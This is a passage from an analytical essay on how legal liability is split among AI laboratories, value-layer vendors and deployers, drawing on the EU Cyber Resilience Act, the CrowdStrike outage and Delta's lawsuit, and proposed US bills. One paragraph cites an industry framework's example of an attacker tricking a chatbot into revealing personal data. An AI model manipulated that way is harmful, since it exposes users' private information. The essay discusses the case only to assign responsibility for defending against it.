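Gloo tells its customers that it accepts no liability for third-party offerings. Under the CRA, a manufacturer can't use that disclaimer with a regulator, and breaking the main duties can bring fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover. The maker of a component that is on the market separately has the same duties for that component, and must give the next firm in the supply chain the information it needs to comply. The AI Act leaves much of this to supplier agreements. Neither law settles which firm pays for a fix.

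Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have also had to report severe security incidents and any flaw that attackers are already using. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, gives the deadlines in its factsheet *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026). The manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the flaw or incident, and a fuller notice within 72 hours. The final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available for a flaw, or within a month of the 72-hour notice for an incident. The manufacturer must also inform the affected users. Reporting does not by itself increase the manufacturer's liability.

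The reporting duty covers products already on the market. Most of the other duties start on 11 December 2027. The first European standard to support the CRA is out, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*.

### Free components and modified products

Much of the code in commercial products is open-source, and people who only contribute to it have no duties under the CRA. Foundations and other organisations that give sustained support to open-source software meant for commercial use have a lighter role as "open-source software stewards". A steward must have a documented security policy and cooperate with the authorities, who can't fine it. It must also report flaws that attackers are exploiting, to the extent that it takes part in development.

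A company that puts free code into a paid product still has all the legal duties for that product. A vendor building on a free downloadable model would have to check the model itself, much as it would be liable for the model's defects under the Product Liability Directive.

A firm that substantially modifies a product and then supplies it becomes its manufacturer, at least for the part it changed. If the change affects the security of the whole product, the firm takes on the manufacturer's duties for all of it. A change is substantial if it affects compliance with the security requirements or alters the purpose for which the manufacturer assessed the product. A fix that only reduces a security risk doesn't count, and adding a menu language usually doesn't either. A new feature may count because it often gives attackers another way in.

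Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a vendor could reverse its principles without making a substantial modification, as long as the product was no less secure and the vendor still sold it for family advice. The Act is the third EU law in this field with its own test for modifications, and none of the three tests is about a change of values.

The CRA also covers fewer value layers than its broad wording suggests. The Commission published guidance in July 2026, and Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) explains that software which users only reach remotely usually falls outside the law. For the law to apply, users have to download, install or otherwise receive the software so that they can run it themselves. The charity's website chat is probably outside the law because its layer is on one company's server and its model is on another's. The law does cover a filter that a customer installs and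 a phone app. It also covers any server the app needs, if the app's manufacturer developed that server or had it developed. A page of principles isn't computer code, so it doesn't count as software.

A vendor that runs its layer on a server is therefore more exposed than other vendors under the Product Liability Directive but less exposed under the CRA.

### One faulty update

CrowdStrike, an American security company, sells Falcon, a program that monitors computers for signs of attack. Falcon runs so deep inside Microsoft's Windows that an error in it can crash the whole machine. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent its customers a small file of new detection rules. One rule needed 21 pieces of information, but Falcon supplied only 20. Falcon tried to read the missing one from memory it wasn't allowed to use, and Windows crashed.

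Earlier files had the same mismatch, but they accepted any value for the twenty-first item, so the program never had to read it. The program and the new file each seemed sound until they ran together, which makes this a failure by interaction, although a single company made both. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then more than eight million computers had crashed, and staff had to repair many of them by hand.

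Gizmodo cites an estimate that the outage cost Fortune 500 companies $5.4 billion. Delta Air Lines, among the worst affected, cancelled about 7,000 flights. It put its lost revenue and extra costs at $550 million, partly offset by $50 million in fuel savings.

Delta, CrowdStrike and Microsoft then blamed one another for months, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. CrowdStrike and Microsoft said Delta had handled the incident badly and refused their help. The firms behind the charity's chat could have a similar argument, with the vendor asking why the charity had nobody on duty at night.

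### Delta v. CrowdStrike

Delta Air Lines (2024) sued CrowdStrike in a Georgia state court that October. Its nine claims included breach of contract, gross negligence, computer trespass and product defect. CrowdStrike asked the court to dismiss eight of the nine, according to CRN's *CrowdStrike Seeks Dismissal For Most Of Delta Lawsuit Claims*.

CrowdStrike had good reason to want the dispute confined to the contract. Its lawyer, Michael Carlinsky, said in Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* that the contract would cap any remaining claims in the single-digit millions of dollars. Under that cap, Delta would recover less than 2% of its loss. The charity on terms like Gloo's would recover 3%, so a large customer does not necessarily get a better cap.

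In May 2025 Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe let Delta's most important non-contract claims against CrowdStrike go ahead. Georgia courts normally limit a business that has lost only money to the remedies in its contract, but they make exceptions for duties that the law imposes independently of the contract. A state statute against using someone's computer without authority imposes one such duty. Delta alleged that CrowdStrike installed the update without Delta's knowledge or consent, according to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*.

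Delta's other way to avoid the cap is to prove gross negligence, which Georgia courts, like New York's, generally won't let a contract excuse. Delta had alleged that CrowdStrike would have found the error by testing the update on a single computer. The judge also noted that CrowdStrike's president had publicly admitted the company did something "horribly wrong". The Star's *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025) reports that a narrowed fraud claim also survived, over an alleged promise not to put an unauthorised "back door" into Delta's computers. Transportation Today's headline is misleading, because the judge kept the claims that might get Delta past the cap.

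Delta still has to prove those claims. Neither company appears to have announced a verdict or a settlement since the ruling. A separate US government investigation of Delta's conduct ended in June 2026 (*iTnews' US closes probe into 2024 Delta Air Lines meltdown*).

Others who lost money have had mixed results. Airline passengers sued CrowdStrike directly, but a federal court in Texas dismissed their case in June 2025, according to CrowdStrike (2025). The court held that a federal law on airline deregulation overrides state-law claims about airline services, even when the claims are against an airline's supplier. United Airlines filed claims with its own insurers. All but one paid, and United is suing the one that refused for $5 million, according to Insurance Business' *United Airlines says Homesite alone refused to pay its CrowdStrike claim* (2026).

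A value-layer vendor could use only part of Delta's case. If a laboratory released a new model without testing it, the vendor could allege gross negligence. It could not claim trespass over a hosted model, because the laboratory changes a program only on its own computers.

### Component lists and attestations in the United States

US President Biden called for component lists in a 2021 executive order, after intruders hid malicious code in a routine update to SolarWinds network software that many federal agencies used. From 2022 the White House budget office told agencies to collect a signed attestation from each software supplier that it follows secure development practices. In January 2025 Biden ordered suppliers to back these attestations with evidence, but President Trump cancelled that requirement in June.

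In January 2026 the budget office withdrew the 2022 policy as well, concluding that it was burdensome and put paperwork ahead of security. Each agency now decides whether to ask for an attestation or a component list. Connected medical devices are an exception, because a 2022 statute requires their makers to give regulators a component list.

The budget office had a point because a supplier can sign a general statement about good practice without making its product safer. A statement about specific facts is more useful. If a vendor signs a statement that it tested version 4.2 of its layer on a named model on 28 February, the charity can ask for the results, and a false statement would be good evidence against the vendor later.

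### Which practices suit a value layer

Version numbers carry over easily if they cover the whole combination. Any change to the model, the principles, the filter or the limit on reply length should get a new number. The vendor can do this only if the laboratory identifies its own versions exactly, and laboratories often don't.

Component lists can also cover an AI system's principles. A vendor that wants to keep its principles secret can list a fingerprint of the text, which is a short code that a program calculates from the words. Changing even a comma produces a different code, so the vendor can later prove which text it used without publishing it. The logs needed to find the cause of a failure could record the same code.

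A component list would not have prevented the crash, however, because Delta knew that its computers ran Falcon. Testing the new file on one computer would have prevented it.

**Update notices** need more adapting to suit AI models. Under the CRA, manufacturers must issue security fixes separately from new features where technically feasible, and must let users postpone updates. A laboratory can't easily separate changes to a model this way, because training it to refuse one dangerous request may also change how it talks about marriage. The laboratory could instead keep the old model available for a time and put an urgent fix in a separate filter.

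The CRA's rules on incident reports would need few changes here. Its definition of a severe incident covers some accidents, since the early warning must state whether the manufacturer suspects a malicious act. On a similar timetable, a charity that discovered a dangerous answer would tell the vendor within 24 hours. The vendor would warn every customer on the same version within 72 hours and explain the cause once it had a fix. The report should leave out anything that could identify the user, who may live with the person the conversation is about.

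Software security has a shared definition of a flaw, but that definition does not carry over to an AI system's values. An attacker who takes control of a computer harms a church and a casino alike. Because organizations agree on what counts as a flaw, researchers can publish databases of known flaws, and a program can check a company's component list against them.

Suppose a laboratory updates its model and the model begins to suggest separation sooner to couples who quarrel constantly but aren't violent. A secular counselling service might call this an improvement, while a church's marriage ministry would call it a flaw. A public database could record that the behaviour had changed, but it couldn't list the change as a flaw without taking a side.

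The obvious substitute is to call an answer flawed if it departs from what that customer ordered. This would cover the failure to apply the principles but not the failure by design, because in that case the layer followed its principles. Customers would also need a list of behaviours that count as faults whatever anyone ordered, such as advising someone to stay with a person who is hurting them. Most religious and secular customers could probably agree on that example, but the list would have to stay short to keep their agreement.

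### An inventory entry for a value layer

The US Commerce Department's 2021 baseline for component lists has seven fields: the supplier, the component's name, its version, other identifiers, its relationship to other components, the author of the list and the time of writing. None of them describes behaviour. An entry for the charity's layer would need to, and might look like this:

| Field | Example |
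|---|---|
| Layer | Family-advice layer, version 4.2, released 1 March 2027 |
| Maker | The vendor's name, with a contact for reporting dangerous answers at any hour |
| Model | The laboratory's name, the exact dated version, and whether the laboratory can change it without notice |
| Principles | Version 4, with the text's fingerprint and the names of its author and approvers |
| Priorities and exceptions | Favours reconciliation, except when a user describes being hurt or afraid |
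| Other instructions | Replies of at most 80 words, except when someone may be in danger |
| Filter | Version 2.1; replaces advice to stay with a shelter's number; shows the same number if the filter times out |
| Sources, routing and fine-tuning | 1,200 documents as of 15 February; no routing; no fine-tuning |
| Faults whatever the customer ordered | Advising anyone to stay with a person who is hurting them; giving no helpline number after a report of violence |
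| Latest test of model and layer together | 28 February: gave a helpline number in reply to 297 of 300 messages about violence |
| Known weaknesses | Misses some indirect descriptions, such as "gets rough" |
| Support | Until 1 March 2032, with 20 days' notice of planned changes |

In the failure by design, the charity would have seen before signing that the list of exceptions was empty. In the failure to apply, somebody might have objected to the filter's entry, which would have read "lets answers through if it times out". The failure by interaction is harder to spot in a list. A careful reader might have questioned the limit on reply length, but only the combined test would have shown that the helpline number was missing.

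The vendor would have to spend money keeping the entry accurate and up to date. Most of the fields hold facts that a competent vendor already has, but the test is expensive, and it is the part the charity needs most.

### Notice of a change to the model

A laboratory with thousands of customers can't know which of them would mind a particular change. Its duty to give notice should therefore depend on whether it has changed the model or its safety settings, not on whether it thinks the change matters. A workable notice would contain:

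- the old and new version identifiers and the date of the switch
- measured changes in a few general habits, such as the length of replies, how often the model refuses, how closely it follows a customer's instructions, and how often it offers emergency help
- access to the new version for at least 30 days before the old one disappears, the period that GSA's March draft set for major versions

The vendor would then run its own tests and tell the charity what the change means for its service. Suppose the layer gave a helpline number in reply to 297 of the 300 test messages on the old model and 282 on the new one. That drop is too large to attribute to chance. If a thousand users reported violence in a year, and their messages resembled the test messages, about 60 of them would get no number, up from about 10. The laboratory might have reported only that replies had become 15% shorter, and would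 have had no reason to think that dangerous.

If the vendor finished its tests in 10 days, the charity would have 20 days left. It could move to another model, close the chat at night until the vendor fixed the problem, or ask the vendor to rewrite the instruction on reply length.

Laboratories would object that old models occupy expensive hardware, which is a reason to limit the overlap to weeks but not to abolish it. They would also object that some updates can't wait, and they would be right when people are already using a model to do harm. The laboratory should then make the change at once and send the notice within 24 hours, and the vendor should rerun its tests on violence that day.

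## Proposals for dividing responsibility

Version notices, combined tests and component lists help only if some firm has to produce them, and existing law requires that only in some cases. In Europe, a vendor may be strictly liable for a rule it runs on a server but have no liability for the same rule sent by email. Engineers, scholars and politicians have proposed more general ways to divide responsibility along the chain, and many of these proposals start from who has control.

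### Each firm answers for what it controls

The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026) is the most detailed scheme of this kind. The coalition, an industry group whose founders include Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, divides an AI system into five layers, from the business that uses it down to the model's supplier, and assigns each component exactly one accountable party.

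The coalition gives the example of a customer chatbot that an attacker tricks into revealing personal data. It holds the model provider responsible for the model's weakness to such tricks and for documenting that weakness, and the cloud company responsible for keeping its customers' systems separate. The application developer is responsible for the guardrails and access controls, and the organisation that deployed the chatbot is responsible for deciding which data it could reach. The coalition writes that without such a list, the model provider blames the configuration, the cloud company points to its customer and the application developer cites the model's limitations.

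This works well for a failure to apply. Filtering the output is the application developer's job, and the vendor took it on, so the vendor has to fix the timeout. It works badly for a failure by interaction, because the model and the layer each did what their owners expected and only the combination failed. The firms could solve this by naming the combination as a component and giving it an owner, probably the vendor, the only firm that sees both sides. The framework is also voluntary and mainly about security. Companies can use it to decide who repairs what, but an injured user can't use it to collect 200,000.

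In *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, Hilbert (2026) grades responsibility by intention. He describes five layers of human choice: what the system optimises for, how its developer trains it, how firms deploy it, what the user asks, and who watches for harm afterwards. He argues that a firm's responsibility grows with how specifically it intended the output and how foreseeable that kind of harm was. He compares a language model to a die with an astronomical number of sides, whose maker is responsible for the odds it chose even though it didn't choose any particular roll.

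This puts most of the responsibility for the failure by design on the vendor, because the vendor specifically wanted the model to advise patience, while the laboratory only wanted a model that follows instructions.

Grading responsibility by specific intention rewards vagueness. A vendor that tells the model to "give godly advice" has less specific intentions than one that writes forty careful rules with exceptions, but its product is probably more dangerous. Hilbert can reply that the vague vendor should have foreseen trouble, but then responsibility depends on foreseeability, and intention adds little. He also puts system prompts and the choice of audience in the same layer, so his scheme separates the laboratory from the vendor and the charity more clearly than it separates those two from each other.

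Hilbert thinks American courts are already converging on his principle, and here he overstates the evidence. He describes the Workday case as one in which a court held a company liable, when no court has yet decided whether Workday is liable for anything. (He discloses that he has given expert testimony in litigation over social media algorithms and AI.)

### A precaution that nobody takes

A firm that expects to pay only part of a loss has less reason to prevent it. This is a drawback of dividing liability according to control, even though that division seems fair.

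Suppose a product has a 10% chance of causing a loss of 1,000,000, and the model provider and the vendor can each cut that chance by 3 percentage points by spending 20,000. The provider might train the model to give a helpline number regardless of its instructions, and the vendor might test its layer on reports of violence. Each step reduces the expected loss by 3% of 1,000,000, or 30,000, which is more than it costs, so both are worth taking.

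If courts always split the loss equally, the vendor spends 20,000 on its test but gets only half of the 30,000 reduction in expected loss. It is therefore 5,000 better off doing nothing, whatever the provider does. The provider is in the same position, so neither acts and each expects to pay 50,000, compared with 40,000 if both had acted.

Adjusting the shares doesn't solve this. A 20,000 precaution pays for itself only if the firm bears at least two-thirds of the loss, and two firms can't both bear that much.

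A different rule solves the problem. If only one firm skipped a worthwhile precaution, that firm pays the whole loss. Otherwise, the two firms split it. The table shows the vendor's expected cost, including any spending on the precaution.

| What the firms do | Equal split | Whoever skipped pays |
|---|---|---|
| Both act | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| Only the vendor skips | 35,000 | 70,000 |
| Only the provider skips | 55,000 | 20,000 |
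| Both skip | 50,000 | 50,000 |

Under the second rule, acting is cheaper than not acting for both the vendor and the provider, whatever the other does. American judges already have a test for which precautions are worthwhile. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a runaway barge, Judge Learned Hand compared the cost of a precaution with the expected loss it would prevent.

The example assumes that both firms know the odds and care only about money, that every loss leads to a claim, and that the two precautions don't overlap. It also assumes that both firms can pay the claims. A vendor worth 250,000 can't lose more than that. If it skips the test while the provider takes its precaution, it expects to lose 7% of 250,000, or 17,500, which is less than the test costs. It will skip the test however strict the law is, unless it has to buy insurance and the insurer requires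 the test.

Courts also have to identify which firm skipped which precaution, though not in every case. If a court splits the loss equally when it can't tell, taking a precaution still saves a firm money as long as the court can tell more than one time in seven. Blaming the wrong firm does more damage than failing to identify the careless one. If courts blame the careful firm as often as the careless one, each firm again pays half the loss on average, and neither takes precautions.

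For a value layer, the hardest part may be deciding who should have taken the precaution. In the failure by interaction, someone should have tested the layer and the model together on messages about violence. The vendor could have done this most easily, but the laboratory and the charity could have done it too. A court that held the wrong one responsible would encourage the wrong party to act next time.

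### Duties on the laboratory, or on those who build on it

Regulators can require precautions in advance instead of leaving courts to find out who skipped them, but they then have to choose which firm to regulate. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) compares three options for regulating companies that modify other companies' models by fine-tuning, added software or other means. Most value-layer vendors belong to this group.

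Governments could put duties on modifiers, such as testing the changed model and reporting incidents. But there are many modifiers, from individuals to large corporations, and they may know too little about the underlying model to find the risks they have created.

The second option is to make the laboratory build in safeguards and limit what its customers can change. An advantage is that laboratories are few and well resourced. But no laboratory can predict every modification, and one that is held responsible for what its customers do may become too restrictive.

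Governments could also issue voluntary guidance and clarify how existing injury law applies to those who modify AI systems. This option burdens firms least but may not reduce the risks enough.

Williams and colleagues recommend issuing guidance now. Whenever a government regulates AI laboratories, they recommend that it also give the laboratories some duties concerning downstream changes to their models. They would add duties for the firms making those changes only where the firms could still raise a risk to an unacceptable level.

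Proposals to make laboratories responsible mainly address dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, where most people agree on what a laboratory should block. Agreement is harder to reach on values. A laboratory that had to prevent bad marriage advice in every customer's product would end up deciding how far a Catholic charity may discourage separation, and customers buy value layers so that a laboratory doesn't make such decisions. A narrower duty would avoid most of this problem. The law could require a model to give emergency information when a user describes violence, whatever its instructions, and leave the rest to the vendor.

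### How a weak rule can make a product less safe

If regulators put duties only on the firms that build on a model, the laboratory may do less to make the model safe. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) studies this possibility as a game between a laboratory and a specialist, which can be the vendor here.

1. A regulator announces a minimum safety level for the laboratory's model, for the vendor's finished product, or for both.
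2. The firms agree how to share the revenue.
3. The laboratory brings the model up to some level of safety, or withdraws.
4. The vendor raises that level further, leaves it alone, or withdraws. If either firm withdraws, both earn nothing.

Revenue rises in proportion to the product's final safety. Each firm's cost rises with the square of what it contributes, so doubling a contribution quadruples its cost. In symbols, if the laboratory reaches safety β₀, the vendor raises it to β₁ and the laboratory gets a share δ of the revenue, their profits are:

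- laboratory: δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²
- vendor: (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

Here r is the revenue per unit of safety, and c₀ and c₁ are the two firms' cost rates. The values in the table come from these formulas, with r, c₀ and c₁ set to 1 and the revenue split equally.

| Rule | Laboratory adds | Vendor adds | Final safety | Laboratory's profit | Vendor's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
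| Vendor's product must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Vendor's product must reach 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.297 | 0 |
| Model must reach 0.50 and product 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

With no rule, the vendor adds 0.25 to the product's safety whatever the laboratory has done. If the laboratory contributed nothing, safety would end up at 0.25 and the laboratory would lose half its revenue, so it contributes. Once the law requires the vendor to bring safety to 0.49, the laboratory can stop contributing, because the vendor has to make up the difference or leave the market. The product ends up slightly less safe than before, the laboratory earns about 30% more, and the vendor earns almost nothing. PYMNTS's *Study Warns Weak AI Rules Can Make Technology Less Safe* quotes Laufer as saying that such a rule acts as "a tool for the general provider to offload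 the safety burden".

A rule aimed only at the downstream firm reduces safety when the level it requires is below what the firms would have reached without any rule, but high enough that the laboratory profits by relying on it. With the figures in the table, this range is 0.375 to 0.50, so in the worst case the product loses about a quarter of its safety. A requirement below that range changes nothing, and one above it raises safety at the vendor's expense. Laufer and colleagues proved that a harmful range exists for any revenue split that gives both firms a share.

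The last row shows that when the rule applies to both firms, safety doubles and both earn more. They can't achieve this with a simple promise, because once the laboratory has spent its money, the vendor does better by cutting back to 0.25. The same problem arises in the precaution example, and it may help explain why some AI companies ask for regulation.

Laufer explained the result for a general audience in Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, comparing the weak rule to a law that makes restaurants inspect every ingredient but requires nothing of their suppliers. He cautions that the game doesn't evaluate any existing law or show whether a government should use liability, audits or taxes.

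The game has other limits when applied to value layers. In it, safety is a single quantity on which everyone agrees, a regulator enforces the rule perfectly, and customers pay more for a safer product. The vendor can also pay to make up for anything the laboratory leaves out. A real vendor can't retrain a hosted model to recognise indirect descriptions of violence, so a laboratory that neglected this might lose its customers instead of shifting the work to them. A laboratory with thousands of customers also wouldn't cut its safety budget because of a rule that affects only family advice. However, Laufer and colleagues give an example with three specialists in which a downstream rule lowered safety in two of the three fields.

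I would take the result as a warning about one kind of law.

If a government required vendors only to run a keyword filter, which many would have run anyway, it would encourage laboratories to rely on that filter.

### Making each firm prove its own share

An injured user can rarely show how much each firm contributed to the harm. Hilbert suggests borrowing from Superfund, the American law on toxic waste sites. Under that law, the government can make one responsible company pay for a whole cleanup unless the company proves a reasonable basis for a smaller share.

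*Burlington Northern v. United States* (2009) shows how such proof works. Two railway companies leased land to a chemical distributor in California. Their parcel made up 19% of the contaminated site, the distributor had used it for 45% of its time there, and the chemicals that mattered on the parcel accounted for two-thirds of the contamination. The trial judge multiplied the three figures to get about 6%, added half of that to allow for error, and charged the railways 9% of the cost. The Supreme Court accepted this. The distributor had gone out of business, so the public bore most of the remaining cost.

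The main attraction of this approach for AI is that it puts the burden of proof on the firms that have the records. But it also favours whichever firm has the best records and lawyers. Suppose the vendor in the family-advice example is bankrupt, and the laboratory uses replay tests to prove that its share is 10%, so it pays 20,000. The charity never had the vendor's logs, so it can't prove its own share and owes the other 180,000. A fair version would excuse a party from this burden if another party held the evidence and failed to keep it.

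Hilbert also mentions pooled funds. In the United States, a tax on each vaccine dose pays for injuries, and about 60% of the fund's awards come through settlements in which the government doesn't find that the vaccine was the cause. If value-layer products handled 10 million conversations a year and caused ten injuries that each required 200,000 in compensation, a charge of 0.20 per conversation would cover them. Injured users would be paid even if every firm in the chain had closed.

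However, a flat charge removes the reward for taking care. A vendor that tests its layer pays the same 0.20 as one that doesn't, so in the precaution example it would save almost none of the 30,000. The fund could charge careless firms more, but it would then have to find out which ones were careless. Hilbert presents such funds as a supplement to fault-based claims, not a replacement.

### Bills before American lawmakers

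Most of the recent American bills put responsibility on developers, and none has become law. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) announced the outline of the SAFE AI Act, and a discussion draft followed. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the bill would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Most of its measures would start only after 18 months.

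That liability rule suits an AI agent that breaks into a stranger's computer, but it fits the charity's chat poorly because the harm came from an answer and the injured person was the user. In the case of failure by design, the vendor also intended the advice, so much would depend on whose intentions count.

Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, Wu reported in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026). Senators from both parties want to go further and impose civil and criminal liability on makers and users of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

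The AI LEAD Act deals more directly with chains of firms. According to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary, it defines a developer as anyone who produces or substantially modifies a covered product, which would probably include the vendor. Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explains that the Act would bar developers from using contracts to unreasonably limit their liability to deployers, so the charity could challenge a cap of 6,000. But if a developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, a deployer may be held liable in its place and have to seek reimbursement. This protects the user, but the charity could pay 200,000 and be left with a claim against a bankrupt vendor.

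The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, wrote a model bill for US states. The bill would treat the developer of a frontier model as the manufacturer unless a third party substantially and unforeseeably alters the model. A laboratory that invites customers to write system messages could hardly call a family-first instruction unforeseeable. The firms in the chain could be jointly and severally liable, with shares based on their actual contribution to the harm, and contracts that shift a frontier developer's liability onto others would be void. The rule on contracts would mean the vendor no longer had to cover claims against the laboratory. It wouldn't obviously help the charity, because the vendor's cap on its own liability doesn't shift a frontier developer's liability to anyone.

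Two other proposals differ mainly in how they treat laboratories. Senator Marsha Blackburn's discussion draft would impose a duty of care on both developers and deployers, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* (2025) describes Senator Cynthia Lummis's bill, which would instead shield developers from some lawsuits if they disclosed how they trained and specified their models. Vendors could use those disclosures to test their layers better. But a shielded laboratory would bear little or none of the loss, so it would have even less reason to spend 20,000 on preventing it.

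The European debate now extends to harm that AI agents cause during testing, before they go on sale. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discussed the case for new liability rules with Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament.

### Does splitting the work leave nobody to blame?

A legislature can make a firm pay without deciding that anyone behaved badly. Some philosophers doubt that anyone is to blame for harm of this kind. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that people can't fairly be held responsible for a learning machine whose behaviour they can't predict or control. The political theorist Dennis Thompson had earlier described a similar problem in government, which he called the problem of many hands, where so many officials contribute to a decision that none of them seems to have made it. Applied to a value layer, the combined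 argument runs:

1. People are to blame for a harm only if they could have foreseen it and had enough control to prevent it.
2. Nobody in the chain could foresee or control what the chatbot told this user.
3. So nobody is to blame.

The first premise is reasonable if "could have foreseen" includes what people should have found out. A vendor that never tested a message about bruises is at fault for not knowing how its product would respond.

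The second premise is true of the exact words but not of the kind of harm. Hilbert replies to the gap argument that people choose a system's goals, whether to monitor it, and what to do when it goes wrong. The charity couldn't predict any particular answer, but it could predict that frightened people would write at two in the morning, and it could have closed the chat at night.

This reply is weaker when a deployer has formal control that it can't use in practice. A charity on terms like Gloo's isn't even allowed to monitor the product's performance. The charity did accept those terms knowing whom it served, but how much blame it deserves for that depends on whether it could have bought anything better.

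Even if nobody controlled the whole system, the vendor and the laboratory would both be to blame for the failure by interaction if both were careless. The vendor could have prevented the harm by changing its instruction on reply length, and the laboratory by making the helpline number harder to suppress, without either controlling the other's part.

A gap remains when everyone has been careful. Suppose the vendor tested the layer thoroughly, the laboratory gave notice of every change, the charity had staff on duty, and one dangerous answer still got through. Hilbert maintains that the chain of human intention never breaks in current systems. He may be right, but people can make choices without any of them being wrong. If none was, the injury would be an accident, like a rare reaction to a properly tested drug, and strict liability or a pooled fund could pay for it without blaming anyone.

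People in the chain may feel less responsible than they are. David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers for *Dislocated accountabilities in the "AI supply chain"* (2023). The engineers often thought that the questions in ethics guidelines were outside their power, ability or responsibility, and they saw some of this work as the job of the next or previous person in the chain. Building software from separate modules encouraged this view, because an engineer can finish one module without knowing what others will do with it.

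Twenty-seven interviews can't establish how common the attitude is, and engineers who disown a problem in conversation may still fix it at work. But the attitude could easily produce a failure by interaction. If the laboratory's engineers expect the vendor to test for domestic violence, and the vendor's engineers expect the model to handle emergencies, neither team will test the two together.
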